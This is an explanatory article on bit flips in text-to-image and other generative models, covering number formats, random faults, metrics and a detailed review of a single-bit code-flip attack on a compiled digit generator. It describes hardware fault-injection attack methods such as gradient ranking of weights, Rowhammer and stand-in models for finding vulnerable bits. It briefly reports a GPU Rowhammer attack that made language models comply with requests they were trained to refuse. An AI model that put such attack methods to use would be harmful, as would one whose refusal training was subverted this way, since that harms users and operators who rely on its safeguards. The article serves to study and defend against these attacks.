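# Bit flips in text-to-image and other generative models: biased and degraded outputs

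## What is a bit flip in a generative model, and what can it change?

A bit flip is a change in one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Most of the bits in a trained neural network encode its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine what the network computes. One flipped bit can therefore change a model's behaviour even if nobody has retrained it or edited its program.

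A generative model is a network that produces new material, such as an image, a video or a passage of text. In a text-to-image generator, which makes a picture from a written description (the prompt), most single bit flips cause no visible change. Some turn the picture into coloured noise. Others are the hardest to catch because they leave a clean, plausible picture that differs from the one the undamaged model would have made, for example by having an extra object or another background.

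### The parts of a text-to-image generator

Diffusion models, a leading class of image generator, start from random noise and remove it over many small steps until a picture remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator with a text encoder, a denoiser and an image decoder.

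The text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, these numbers form a table of 77 rows, roughly one per word, with 1,024 numbers in each row (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, *Dependability Evaluation of Stable Diffusion with Soft Errors on the Model Parameters*).

The denoiser operates on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, which has 96 by 96 positions for a finished picture of 768 by 768 pixels. The latent starts as random noise. At each step, the denoiser receives the current latent, the step number and the encoded prompt, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. A small routine called the scheduler removes some of that noise, and the cleaner latent becomes the denoiser's input for the next step. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which compares each position of the latent with each row of the encoded prompt and mixes in information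 from the rows that match best. After the last step, the image decoder expands the latent into pixels in a single pass.

Training gives the denoiser one narrow skill. Engineers take a compressed training image, add random noise ε that they know exactly, and adjust the weights to make this quantity small on average:

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here z_t is the noisy latent at step t, τ(y) is the encoded prompt, and ε_θ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, with weights θ. The model generates an image by running the denoiser repeatedly, between 25 and 1,000 times according to Rombach and colleagues. A corrupted weight in the image decoder acts only once per image, but one in the denoiser acts at every step, and after the first step it acts on a latent that its earlier errors have already shifted.

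The denoiser also has most of the weights. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the denoiser of Stable Diffusion at about 860 million weights and the text encoder at 123 million. At 16 bits per weight, the denoiser's weights take up nearly 14 billion bits.

In these versions of Stable Diffusion, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between blocks of the same size. Later systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux run the same loop with a transformer, the architecture behind language models (*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2025). The video generators studied in *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (Coalson, Aahad and colleagues, 2026) also use this loop. They have a text encoder, a transformer denoiser and a decoder, and they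 reuse the denoiser's weights at every step.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces each image in one pass, without such a loop. It is trained through competition between two networks, one that makes images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. After training, only the image-making network is used, and it turns a list of random numbers into an image. A damaged weight can distort the image during that single pass, and no later pass can reduce the error or make it worse.

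### Number formats and a worked example

Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, and the damage from a flip depends mostly on which of those bits it hits. The float16 format works like scientific notation in base 2. It has one sign bit, five exponent bits that set the scale of the number, and ten fraction bits that hold its digits. For ordinary values the rule is:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × 1.fraction

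Take a weight of 0.05. It equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so the exponent field holds 10 (binary 01010), since 10 − 15 = −5. The leading digit of that field counts for 16. If it flips from 0 to 1, the field reads 26, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹¹, or about 3,277. That is 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times the original. (Float16 cannot hold 0.05 exactly. It stores 0.049988, so the precise result is 3,276.)

| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, fraction | Weight |
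|---|---|---|
| none | 0 01010 1001100110 | 0.05 |
| highest exponent bit | 0 **1**1010 1001100110 | about 3,277 |
| second-highest exponent bit | 0 0**0**010 1001100110 | about 0.0002 |
| sign bit | **1** 01010 1001100110 | −0.05 |
| lowest fraction bit | 0 01010 100110011**1** | 0.05 plus about 0.00003 |

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. If a bit flip raises one weight to 3,277 while every other weight in the sum is below 1, that weight's product can swamp the rest. In a layer that processes the latent position by position, the same weight contributes to the result at every position, so the error spreads to all 9,216 positions at full latent resolution.

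The effect of a flip also depends on whether the bit held a 0 or a 1. Any float16 number smaller than 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. Gao and colleagues found that all the weights in the transformer layers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 were smaller than 1, so flipping that bit always enlarges the weight. The second-highest exponent bit held a 1 in 68.7% of them. Flipping it to 0 divides the weight by 256, which is close to deleting it, and losing one weight hardly affects a large network. Every other bit held a 0 or a 1 about equally often, and flips there make only small changes. This is consistent with their experiments on the generated images, where only flips in the highest exponent bit caused an obvious drop in score.

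Coalson and colleagues describe a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, as the standard one for deployed models. It uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the fraction, so it covers a far wider range of sizes than float16 but with less precision. The highest exponent bit now adds 128 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ and turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Flipping the sign bit still gives −0.05. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by about 0.00024, which is eight times the change in float16 but still very small.

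Some flips turn a weight into infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result. Both formats reserve an exponent field full of ones for these values. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity when its highest exponent bit flips, and a weight between 1 and 2 becomes NaN. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives about 3.1 × 10³⁸ as the result for 1.5 in the 32-bit format, but that format defines the resulting bit pattern as NaN. A weight that stays finite can also lead to infinity or NaN. The largest finite float16 value is 65,504, so multiplying a weight of 3,277 by an input of 21 gives infinity. Later arithmetic on infinities can yield NaN, which then spreads to whatever the network computes from it.

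Many deployed models use 8-bit integers to save memory. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) sets out a common scheme. Engineers choose a range from −α to α for a group of weights, divide it into equal steps, and store each weight as a whole number of steps between −127 and 127:

stored integer = round(127 × weight / α)

With α = 0.5, a weight of 0.05 becomes the integer 13. Flipping the lowest bit makes it 12, which changes the weight by about 0.004. The highest bit carries the sign, and in the usual encoding (two's complement) it counts for −128, so flipping it turns 13 into −115 and the weight into about −0.45. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes it as a notable drawback of this encoding that a very small number can become a very large one of the opposite sign.

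Even so, no flip in the integer can push this weight much beyond 0.5 in either direction, whereas a flip in bfloat16 can make it almost arbitrarily large. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that found fixed-point weights more robust than floating-point ones in convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition. The scheme has a weak spot in the scale factor, a real number that the whole group of weights shares. A flip there would resize all of them at once, but there are far fewer scale factors than weights, so a random flip will seldom hit one.

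### Where a flip lands and what causes it

A flip in a stored weight is a memory fault. Until someone reloads the model, every computation that uses the weight uses the wrong value, in each denoising step of each picture for each user.

A computational fault is a bit flip in an intermediate result, one of the temporary values that pass from layer to layer while the network runs. It may spoil the current picture, but it happens once and leaves the weights intact, so the remaining steps run normally and the next picture is unaffected. *DRIFT* (Wen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies such faults in image generators, caused by running a chip at a lower voltage or a faster clock than its timing allows. This saves energy or time but sometimes leaves a circuit too little time to finish a calculation.

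Flips can also occur in the program code that runs the model. *ObfusBFA* (2025) distinguishes attacks on code from attacks on weights, which it describes as more common, and explains that a few flipped bits in an executable or a code library can make the program perform the wrong computation. *JITterFlip* (2026), a study of the software that serves language models, includes an attack that makes the service much slower but leaves the answers correct.

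All of these can happen by accident. An accidental flip is called a random fault. Gao and colleagues point to cosmic rays and other radioactive particles, which disturb the charge in a memory cell, and note that smaller transistors are more susceptible. Electromagnetic interference, manufacturing defects and ageing hardware also cause flips. Error-correcting memory repairs some of them before they do harm.

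A bit-flip attack is a form of fault injection that deliberately flips a small number of bits in weights held in main memory to induce malicious behaviour (*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, 2026). These attacks most often exploit a physical effect called Rowhammer. Main memory stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. Repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, even though no program has written to them (*SBFA*, 2025).

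An accident and an attack can flip the same bit, but only an attacker chooses which one. A random flip in a float16 weight hits the highest exponent bit one time in sixteen, and the weight itself is a random one among hundreds of millions. An attacker who has studied the model's weights can search for the bit that does the most damage, or a particular kind of damage. SBFA, for instance, presents a method for breaking a language model with a single chosen flip.

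Studies of random faults report the average effect of many randomly chosen bit flips, while studies of attacks report the effect of the most effective flips the researchers could find. An attack can be devastating even when the average effect of random flips is small. A successful attack also doesn't show how often random faults cause generators to fail.

### CLIP score, FID and LPIPS

Researchers mostly use automatic scores to compare pictures from a damaged generator with pictures from an intact one. Each score measures one aspect of the damage.

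The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a network that learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to turn an image or a text into a list of numbers, in such a way that a picture and its own caption get similar lists. The score compares the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them. Gao and colleagues compute it as:

CLIP score = 100 × max(0, cos(image, text))

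Real scores stay far below 100, although the scale looks like a percentage. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the measure to grade image captions, reports cosines generally between roughly 0 and 0.4. It multiplies them by 2.5 instead of 100, so its scores look quite different for the same match. On the scale of Gao and colleagues, five pictures from an undamaged Stable Diffusion scored between 26.03 and 33.96, with an average of 30.22. Scores evidently vary by several points between prompts even without damage, so the effect of damage is better judged by the drop in score for the same prompt.

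The score reacts to wrong objects. When Hessel and colleagues swapped a single noun in a caption, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it rated the true caption higher in 87.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It is much weaker on arrangement. According to *When Cultures Meet* (2025), it is insensitive to wrong spatial relations and to attributes attached to the wrong object, and largely unaffected by word order and negation. Part of the reason, according to *RA-ClipScore* (2026), is that CLIP compresses the whole image into one list of numbers, which limits how much local detail survives.

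The average CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, may not reveal biased outputs. A picture of a male doctor and a picture of a female doctor both match the prompt "a doctor", so if a bit flip made every doctor male, the score might barely move.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images, usually real photographs and generated ones. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) describes the procedure. An image-recognition network called Inception-V3 turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The method then summarises each set by the mean μ of those numbers and by their covariance Σ, which records how they vary together, and treats both sets as bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds. The distance between the clouds is:

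FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and two sets with identical statistics score 0.

*EMoE* (2025) points out that FID needs many images for a reliable estimate and does not take the prompt into account. A generator that drew realistic cats for every dog prompt could still score well if the whole set of images had the right mix. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) adds that the features of real images often do not follow the Gaussian distribution that FID assumes, and that a network trained to recognise objects becomes insensitive to texture, sharpness and local coherence, where people would notice flaws. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) reports that FID does not always rise as images become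 more distorted, which is a problem when using it to measure damage.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two individual images. It feeds both through a trained vision network and measures how far the network's internal responses differ, patch by patch. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a more visible difference. The comparison makes sense only if both images were generated from the same random noise. With different noise, even an undamaged generator makes two quite different images from one prompt, so a high score wouldn't necessarily indicate damage. Wen and colleagues therefore fix the starting noise.

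Even then, LPIPS measures only how much a picture changed. A flip that replaces one good picture with another equally good one can raise the score as much as a flip that adds blotches. The score also doesn't depend on the prompt.

Averaging any of these measures over many pictures hides the damage when only a few are ruined. Coalson and colleagues scored their videos with a different and much larger set of measures, then inspected a sample by eye and concluded that the scores understated the visible failures.

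## Why have image generators been studied less than classifiers?

Image generators have probably been studied less mainly because damage to them is harder to measure. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "goldfish" or "school bus", so researchers can measure damage by counting errors. They can't do this for a generator, because a prompt has no single correct picture. Bit-flip research also began with classifiers, which explains part of the gap. These explanations involve some guesswork, because no study has examined why researchers chose the models they did.

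### How researchers find the weak bits of a classifier

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tried to ruin image classifiers with as few bit flips as possible. They worked on classifiers that store each weight as an integer of eight bits or fewer, because floating-point classifiers were too easy to break. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to break a floating-point ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, while 100 random flips lowered the 8-bit version's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

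Finding the few bits that matter therefore takes something better than chance. Rakin and colleagues used the gradient, which engineers already compute when they train a network. The loss L is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w increases. If a flip changes the weight by Δw, then roughly:

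change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂w × Δw

The most damaging flips make this product large and positive. Suppose the 8-bit weight from the worked example above, stored as the integer 13 and worth about 0.05, has a gradient of −2. Flipping its highest bit lowers the weight by about 0.5, for a predicted rise in loss of about 1. Flipping its lowest bit lowers the weight by about 0.004, for a predicted rise of 0.008. If the gradient were +2, both flips would reduce the loss, so an attacker would not choose either.

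The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and a jump of 0.5 is large for a weight that starts at 0.05. Rakin and colleagues therefore used the ranking only to choose candidates, then ran the network with candidates flipped to see which flip did the most harm.

All this takes little computation, because one forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients of all the weights. A small batch of pictures is enough, and the experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, used 256. In those experiments, flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, and the larger ResNet-50 needed 11 flips out of 204 million bits. Those results are from 2019, and later attacks need fewer flips. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports that flipping two sign bits reduces ResNet-50's accuracy by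 99.8%.

The 0.1% accuracy matters as much as the number of flips, because it is what blind guessing would achieve with 1,000 categories. Rakin and colleagues explain that their attack can't push accuracy down to zero because the same damaged network has to classify pictures from every category. A network that labels every picture "goldfish", for example, still labels the goldfish correctly. Researchers can therefore agree on when an attack on a classifier is complete, and compare methods by how many flips they need to reach that point.

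A fixed list of categories also lets an attacker specify an exact error. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) made an 8-bit ResNet-18 assign a chosen picture to a chosen wrong category. They succeeded every time, with 7.37 flips on average, and accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.09%. Researchers can measure both the success and the stealth of this attack by counting right and wrong answers.

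### What changes when the output is a picture

Rakin and colleagues used the undamaged network's own outputs, not human labels, as the "correct answers". An undamaged generator can supply the same kind of reference if the starting noise is fixed.

A changed output is harder to interpret in an image generator than in a classifier. If a bit flip changes a classifier's label from "goldfish" to "school bus", the classifier has almost certainly got worse. But when a flip makes an image generator move the goldfish to the left of the picture or put it in another bowl, the image still matches the prompt, so nobody can say that an error has occurred.

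Total failure is just as hard to define. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked both classifiers and a small GAN, and they needed two definitions of a vulnerable bit. A bit in a classifier is vulnerable if flipping it reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing, which is one divided by the number of categories. For a generator, the flip must drastically change the quality or meaning of the images, and somebody has to decide how much change is drastic. Pure static is obviously a failure, but it has no fixed value on the usual scores, whereas random guessing on ImageNet has an accuracy of 0.1%.

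Image generators also take more computation to test. Testing one bit flip in a classifier on 256 pictures takes 256 passes through the network, while generating 256 pictures with a diffusion model that uses 50 denoising steps takes 12,800 passes through the denoiser. Computing a gradient from the finished picture back to the weights is even harder, because the calculation has to run backwards through all 50 steps.

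Researchers also have to choose which of a generator's networks to damage, and so far they have mostly chosen the denoiser. Coalson and colleagues left out the text encoder and the decoder, and Gao and colleagues flipped bits only in transformer layers inside the U-Net.

Coalson and colleagues say text-to-video models differ from the networks in earlier fault studies because they denoise repeatedly, their frames depend on each other and in time, and there is no yes-or-no test for a correct output. Only the first and last of these differences apply to still-image generators. Wen and colleagues call existing analysis of diffusion models "scarce" and expect these models to respond differently to errors because they run many steps and produce images.

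However, Coalson and colleagues use their list to argue that older results don't carry over to video and that video models are especially vulnerable, not to explain why generators have been studied less. That explanation is an inference, as is the idea that random starting noise or the number of component networks discouraged researchers.

Computing demands look like the weakest part of this inference. Coalson and colleagues injected more than 300,000 faults and generated a video for each one, so a university group can evidently run a very large experiment, at least when it picks its flips at random. Researchers have also studied bit flips in language models, even though those models run in a loop too, with one pass for each word fragment they write.

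The lack of a correct answer is a bigger obstacle, but it hinders judging the damage more than finding the weak bits. *Bit-Flip Attack* needed a batch of real pictures, but *ZeBRA* (2021) attacks classifiers using synthetic data. The simplest version of Galil and colleagues' method doesn't run the network, and picks weights by rules of thumb such as their size. This requires no categories or labels, so someone could try it on an image generator. Their tests cover 60 classifiers, along with language models and networks that detect or outline objects, but no image generators.

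A diffusion model has a kind of correct answer, the known noise that its denoiser learns to predict. In principle, researchers could use the gradient of the denoiser's error at a single step in place of the gradient of a classifier's loss, without running all the steps. Judging the effect on the finished picture would be harder, because a larger error in predicting noise doesn't show whether the picture has turned to static, gained an extra tree or only changed its lighting. For that, researchers still need CLIP score, FID, LPIPS and visual inspection.

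### Hardware, code and safety cases

Attacks on weights came late even for classifiers. Rakin and colleagues suggest this was because people regarded neural networks as robust to changes in their weights, and because the networks ran mostly on high-performance machines with built-in checks on their data. Then engineers learned to compress networks enough to run on phones and other small devices, which often lack those checks.

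Large generators have mostly run on big machines. Coalson and colleagues note that video models, because of their size, need large installations of graphics processors (GPUs). As late as 2023, Chen and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether GPU memory was vulnerable to bit-flip attacks. This presumably made image generators look like a poor target. GPU memory is now known to be vulnerable. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) cites a Rowhammer attack on it that made language models comply with requests they had been trained to refuse.

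Timing also played a part. The design behind Stable Diffusion dates from 2021, two years after *Bit-Flip Attack*. Gao and colleagues call the model's release a milestone because it was the first open-source model to generate high-quality images with modest memory and computing power. Ranking bits by gradient requires access to the weights, so before that release outsiders had no comparable text-to-image model to work on. Timing can't fully explain the gap, though, because a generator was already available to attack. Researchers published DCGAN, the GAN that Chen and colleagues attacked, in 2015.

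By then, classifier researchers had code, models and tools they could reuse. Bai and colleagues published their code. Galil and colleagues took 48 of their ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), a study of random faults, cites a 2020 tool for injecting faults into programs built on TensorFlow, a common machine-learning framework. Researchers developing a new classifier attack can reuse the networks, test pictures and scoring from the previous one, and reviewers know what a good result looks like. Anyone starting on image generators had to make most of those choices from scratch, though this is less true now that Coalson and colleagues have released their fault-injection code.

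Classifiers also had applications in which errors were more alarming. Bai and colleagues motivate their work with face recognition, medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, and Galil and colleagues also use the example of self-driving cars. A car that misreads a road sign can kill someone within seconds, whereas a person looking at a strange picture can usually discard it and ask for another. The more serious harms from a damaged generator take longer to explain. For example, its pictures could end up in the training data of a medical classifier. No author says that this difference steered researchers away from generators, but it probably had some effect.

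### The shift to language models

When researchers moved beyond image classifiers, they tended to keep the same scoring method. *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* (2025) applied gradient ranking to graph neural networks, which process linked data such as papers that cite one another, but it still measured accuracy on a classification task.

Language models are a more interesting case because they are generative. *SBFA* described bit-flip work on them as limited in September 2025. That has changed quickly:

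- *BitHydra* (2025), from May, is about making a language model more expensive to run.
- *BitFlipScope* (2025), from December, deals with locating and repairing corrupted weights.
- *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* followed in January 2026, and Galil and colleagues included language models in their paper of March.
- Lin and colleagues published *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* in August.
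- *From Token Changes to Task Failures* and *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* both date from November.

With *SBFA* and *JITterFlip*, that makes nine papers in about a year and a half, and the list is surely incomplete.

The difficulty of studying generative models can't explain why image generators have been studied less, because language models are generative too and researchers have found a way to test them. They give the language model questions with known answers, which in effect makes it a classifier during the test. *SBFA* uses MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, and SST-2, a task of sorting sentences into positive and negative. An attack succeeds when accuracy falls below chance, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2.

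*SBFA* also ranks weights in a familiar way. It multiplies the size of a weight's gradient by the largest change that one flip could make to the weight, counting only flips that keep the weight within its layer's normal range. This restriction makes the corrupted weight hard to spot and avoids the infinities that exponent flips can produce. A shortcut lets the search skip most weights, so in Qwen3-14B it scored only 15,569 of about 14.8 billion. Flipping one bit then lowered the model's MMLU score from 77% to 0%.

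An accuracy of 0% is lower than guessing would give, which is unusual in classifier research. The accuracy is probably this low because a damaged language model can reply with something that isn't one of the four options, and *SBFA* counts only exact matches as correct. *BitFlipScope* describes a similar collapse in an earlier attack, where three bit flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of LLaMA3 8B from 67.3% to 0%.

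Lin and colleagues measured their attack's success by the length of the model's output, which a program can count without needing correct answers. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks ("experts") and a router that picks a few of them for each word fragment. Certain experts are closely involved in ending a reply. The attack flips bits in the router to steer the model away from those experts, so the model keeps writing and a customer who pays by length gets a larger bill.

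These authors also had to limit computation, as a diffusion researcher would. They call the 2019 search infeasible for models with billions of weights because every candidate bit requires a full pass through the network. Instead, they ran the model once on a set of queries, stored its intermediate results and tested the flips on the router alone. This kind of research can still be feasible when each full test takes a lot of computation, provided that somebody finds a smaller calculation that predicts the outcome.

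*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips* examined the effects of individual bit flips in three language models and nine vision-language models built on them. Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text, so the study doesn't fill the gap in research on image generators.

The effects varied widely. The study used several methods to choose bits, including the 2019 search by Rakin and colleagues, and tested the top 64 bits from each method one at a time. Of the 64 bits that the 2019 search chose in Mistral-7B, 44 cut accuracy on exam questions by at least half, while none of those it chose in Llama-2-7B did. But at least 14 of the Llama bits made the model give the same answer, mostly "A", to more than half of the questions, while reducing accuracy by less than a tenth of its original value.

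This is the closest thing in this research to the generator that draws only male doctors, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed it. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* makes a related criticism of random-fault studies of language models, which report an overall error rate or the share of outputs that changed, but not how many of the changes did any harm. LPIPS has the same weakness for pictures. Having a correct answer makes damage easier to measure, but researchers may still not measure the damage that matters.

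### Four studies of image and video generators

Searching preprints by topic turns up four studies of bit flips in models that generate images or video. There may be more, since such searches can miss papers, especially those that treat a generator as a side experiment.

| Study | Date | Generator | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | September 2023 | DCGAN, a small GAN | deliberately chosen, in the program code |
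| Gao and colleagues | April 2024 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | random weights, mostly the highest exponent bit |
| Wen and colleagues | April 2026 | several diffusion models for images | random, in intermediate results |
| Coalson and colleagues | 2026 | three text-to-video models | random, in weights and in intermediate results |

Gao and colleagues knew of no earlier work on transformer-based image diffusion models, and Coalson and colleagues knew of none on text-to-video. The next study in the table came two years after the Stable Diffusion study. The last two both appeared in 2026, which may mean interest is growing, but two papers are weak evidence of a trend.

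The four papers also mostly study accidental bit flips. Only Chen and colleagues chose their bits deliberately, and 15 of the 16 compiled programs they attacked were classifiers. In 2019, Rakin and colleagues searched classifiers for the most damaging bit, but none of the four papers does this for a diffusion model. Coalson and colleagues suspect that an attacker could exploit the changes they saw in their videos, but they list as an open question whether anyone can produce such changes on purpose.

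## What did the first bit-flip attack on an image generator show?

In the first bit-flip attack on an image generator, flipping one bit made a generator of handwritten digits draw almost nothing but 1s and 9s. Other single flips lowered the quality of the digits or made them unreadable. Chen and colleagues presented these results at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. The preprint, *Unveiling Signle-Bit-Flip Attacks on DNN Executables* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), reports the same experiment and claims to be the first to consider attacking generative models as well as classifiers.

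Chen and colleagues write that an attacker targeting a generator aims to "temper the generation results to get biased or distorted outputs", where "temper" probably means "tamper with". The generator is a side experiment in their paper, which is about classifiers, and it appears in their conference slides only after the "Thank You" slide.

Their flips hit the program code and leave the weights alone, which sets this work apart from most bit-flip research.

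### Why compiling a model exposes its code

Researchers usually run a neural network in a framework such as PyTorch, which reads a description of the network, works out the operations as it runs, and passes the heavy arithmetic to separate libraries. A deep-learning compiler instead translates the trained network in advance into machine instructions for one type of processor. The compiled program usually runs faster and can run on phones and ordinary processors. Chen and colleagues used two compilers, Amazon's TVM and Meta's Glow.

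The compiled program usually stores its instructions and weights in separate sections. The instructions contain the network's structure: the order of the layers, the loops that do the arithmetic, and the calculations that determine where in memory each result goes. They don't change between pictures, so a flip in them, like a flip in a stored weight, lasts until someone reloads the program.

When a model runs in a framework, its structure is stored among the constantly changing data of a Python program, where the effect of a flip is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues call attacks on the structure there an open problem. The framework's libraries are an easier target. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (2024) describes FrameFlip, an attack that ruins a network's answers by flipping one bit in library code that PyTorch and TensorFlow both use. An uncompiled model is therefore still vulnerable, although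 its structure is harder to attack than a compiled model's.

Attacks on code also require less knowledge than attacks on weights. Gradient ranking needs a copy of the weights, which companies often keep secret, but a model's structure is often public. Given the same structure and settings, a compiler produces the same instructions whatever the weights are, so an attacker who knows the structure can train and compile a stand-in whose code is identical to the victim's. The compilers offer few settings, so the attacker can try them all. The attacker then finds harmful bits by flipping bits in the stand-in and observing the effects.

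The stand-in's weights differ from the victim's, and a flip that ruins one network may have no effect on another with the same code. For example, if a flip makes a loop skip some of a layer's inputs, the result hardly changes when the victim's weights for those inputs are close to zero. When Chen and colleagues trained the same classifier structures on three different datasets, only about half of the harmful bits in one version were also harmful in the other two.

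They got around this by training ten stand-in models on random noise with arbitrary labels and keeping only the bits that ruined all ten. About 70% of those bits also ruined the victim model, compared with about 2% of code bits picked at random. They tested this on three classifier architectures, in full-precision and 8-bit versions, but not on any generator. It is unknown whether harmful bits carry over from one GAN to another.

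The threat model's other assumptions about the attacker are fairly modest. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same physical machine as the victim and can send the victim normal requests to see whether its outputs have changed. The attacker has no access to the victim's files or training data and doesn't rely on a software bug, but the machine's memory must be vulnerable to Rowhammer.

### Code flips compared with weight flips

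A flip in a weight changes one number, sometimes by an enormous factor, while a flip in the code changes an instruction that may handle every number in a layer. Storing weights as 8-bit integers therefore gives little protection. It limits how far a flip can move a weight but not how much a flip can change an instruction, and it adds conversion steps that make the code longer. In Chen and colleagues' physical test, 8-bit classifiers needed 1.4 to 1.6 flips on average, hardly more than the others.

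Chen and colleagues compare their single-flip attack with earlier attacks on weights, which needed between 12 and 24 flips on average, and say that to their knowledge nobody had ruined a network with one flip before. The comparison is fair for 8-bit models but not for floating-point models, because Rakin and colleagues had already broken a floating-point classifier in 2019 by flipping one exponent bit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that full-precision models take few flips to break. They didn't flip any weights in their generator, so the paper can't show whether weight flips do more harm to a generator than the kind they used.

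The authors' findings are much more relevant to deliberate attacks than to random faults, which would mostly hit the generator's weights rather than its code. The generator has 3.6 million weights, which take up about 115 million bits at 32 bits each, while the authors counted 220,560 bits of code. A random flip somewhere in the program would therefore hit a weight about 520 times as often as it hit the code, and only about one flip in 7,000 would land on a code bit that they classed as vulnerable.

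### The digit generator

Chen and colleagues trained their generator, a DCGAN, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compiled the generator with TVM. It is tiny by current standards; Stable Diffusion's denoiser has about 240 times as many weights. The DCGAN's only input is random numbers, so users can't choose which digit it produces.

The researchers then searched the code for bits that would do harm if flipped. They simulated the flips, which doesn't require Rowhammer because anyone with a copy of a compiled program can flip a bit by editing the file. They counted a bit as vulnerable only if flipping it alone did damage without crashing the program.

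Of the 220,560 code bits, 16,634 met the test, or 7.54%. That is the highest share among the 16 programs in the published paper.

The total of 220,560 bits is lower than a table in the preprint suggests. The table gives the size of the generator's code section as 42.4 kilobytes, or roughly 340,000 bits. The lower figure may exclude helper code unrelated to drawing, since Chen and colleagues mention leaving out such code for the programs compiled with Glow. If all the missing bits were harmless, about 5% of the bits in the whole section would be vulnerable.

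### What the 7.54% counts

A larger uncertainty concerns the word "vulnerable". For the generator, a bit qualified if flipping it had at least one of these effects:

- 85% of the pictures changed their label.
- The FID score rose above its 85th percentile.
- The average LPIPS score rose above its 85th percentile.

The generator doesn't label its own pictures, so the labels presumably came from a classifier applied to each picture before and after the flip. This test is the clearest of the three. If the ten digits were equally common at first, a flip that turned every picture into a 1 would change 90% of the labels and pass the test.

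The other two tests are harder to interpret because neither version of the paper specifies which scores the 85th percentile was calculated from. The 85th percentile is the value that 85% of the scores don't exceed, so it means little without that information.

If the list contains the scores for all the flips, as it appears to, and those scores are all different, then 15% of the flips would pass on FID alone. That would be about 33,000 bits, twice the number the paper reports for all three tests together.

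This reading works only if a great many flips gave the same score, which is quite possible because many code flips have no effect. According to Chen and colleagues' slides, about 98% of random code flips failed as attacks, either crashing the program or doing nothing. If more than 85% of the flips on the list left the pictures unchanged, the 85th percentile would be the score of the undamaged generator. Any bit whose flip raised the FID, even slightly, would then count as vulnerable.

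The list might instead contain only flips that changed the pictures. The worst 15% by each score would then pass even if all the changes were slight, so the count would mostly reflect the researchers' choice of threshold. A third possibility is that the percentile comes from repeated batches of pictures by the undamaged generator. That threshold would be more sensible because it is based on normal variation, but it would still be low, because about 15% of undamaged batches would exceed it too.

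The released code is probably enough to settle the question. The *Research Artifact for Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* page links to the experiment scripts. Checking the 7.54% itself would take more effort because, according to the page, the data (close to 100 gigabytes of weights, programs and results) is on an internal server and available only on request.

In the 15 classifier programs, between 0.52% and 3.14% of bits were vulnerable. A classifier bit counted as vulnerable only if flipping it reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while a generator bit could meet any of three criteria, two of which may have included mild damage. The two sets of figures therefore can't be compared to show that generators are more fragile.

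A looser test would presumably have raised the classifiers' share as well. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used two tests for classifiers in *BITSHIELD*, a study by members of the same group of a defence for compiled models. In their initial survey, they counted a flip only if it reduced the classifier to guessing, but when they evaluated the defence, a 3% drop in accuracy was enough.

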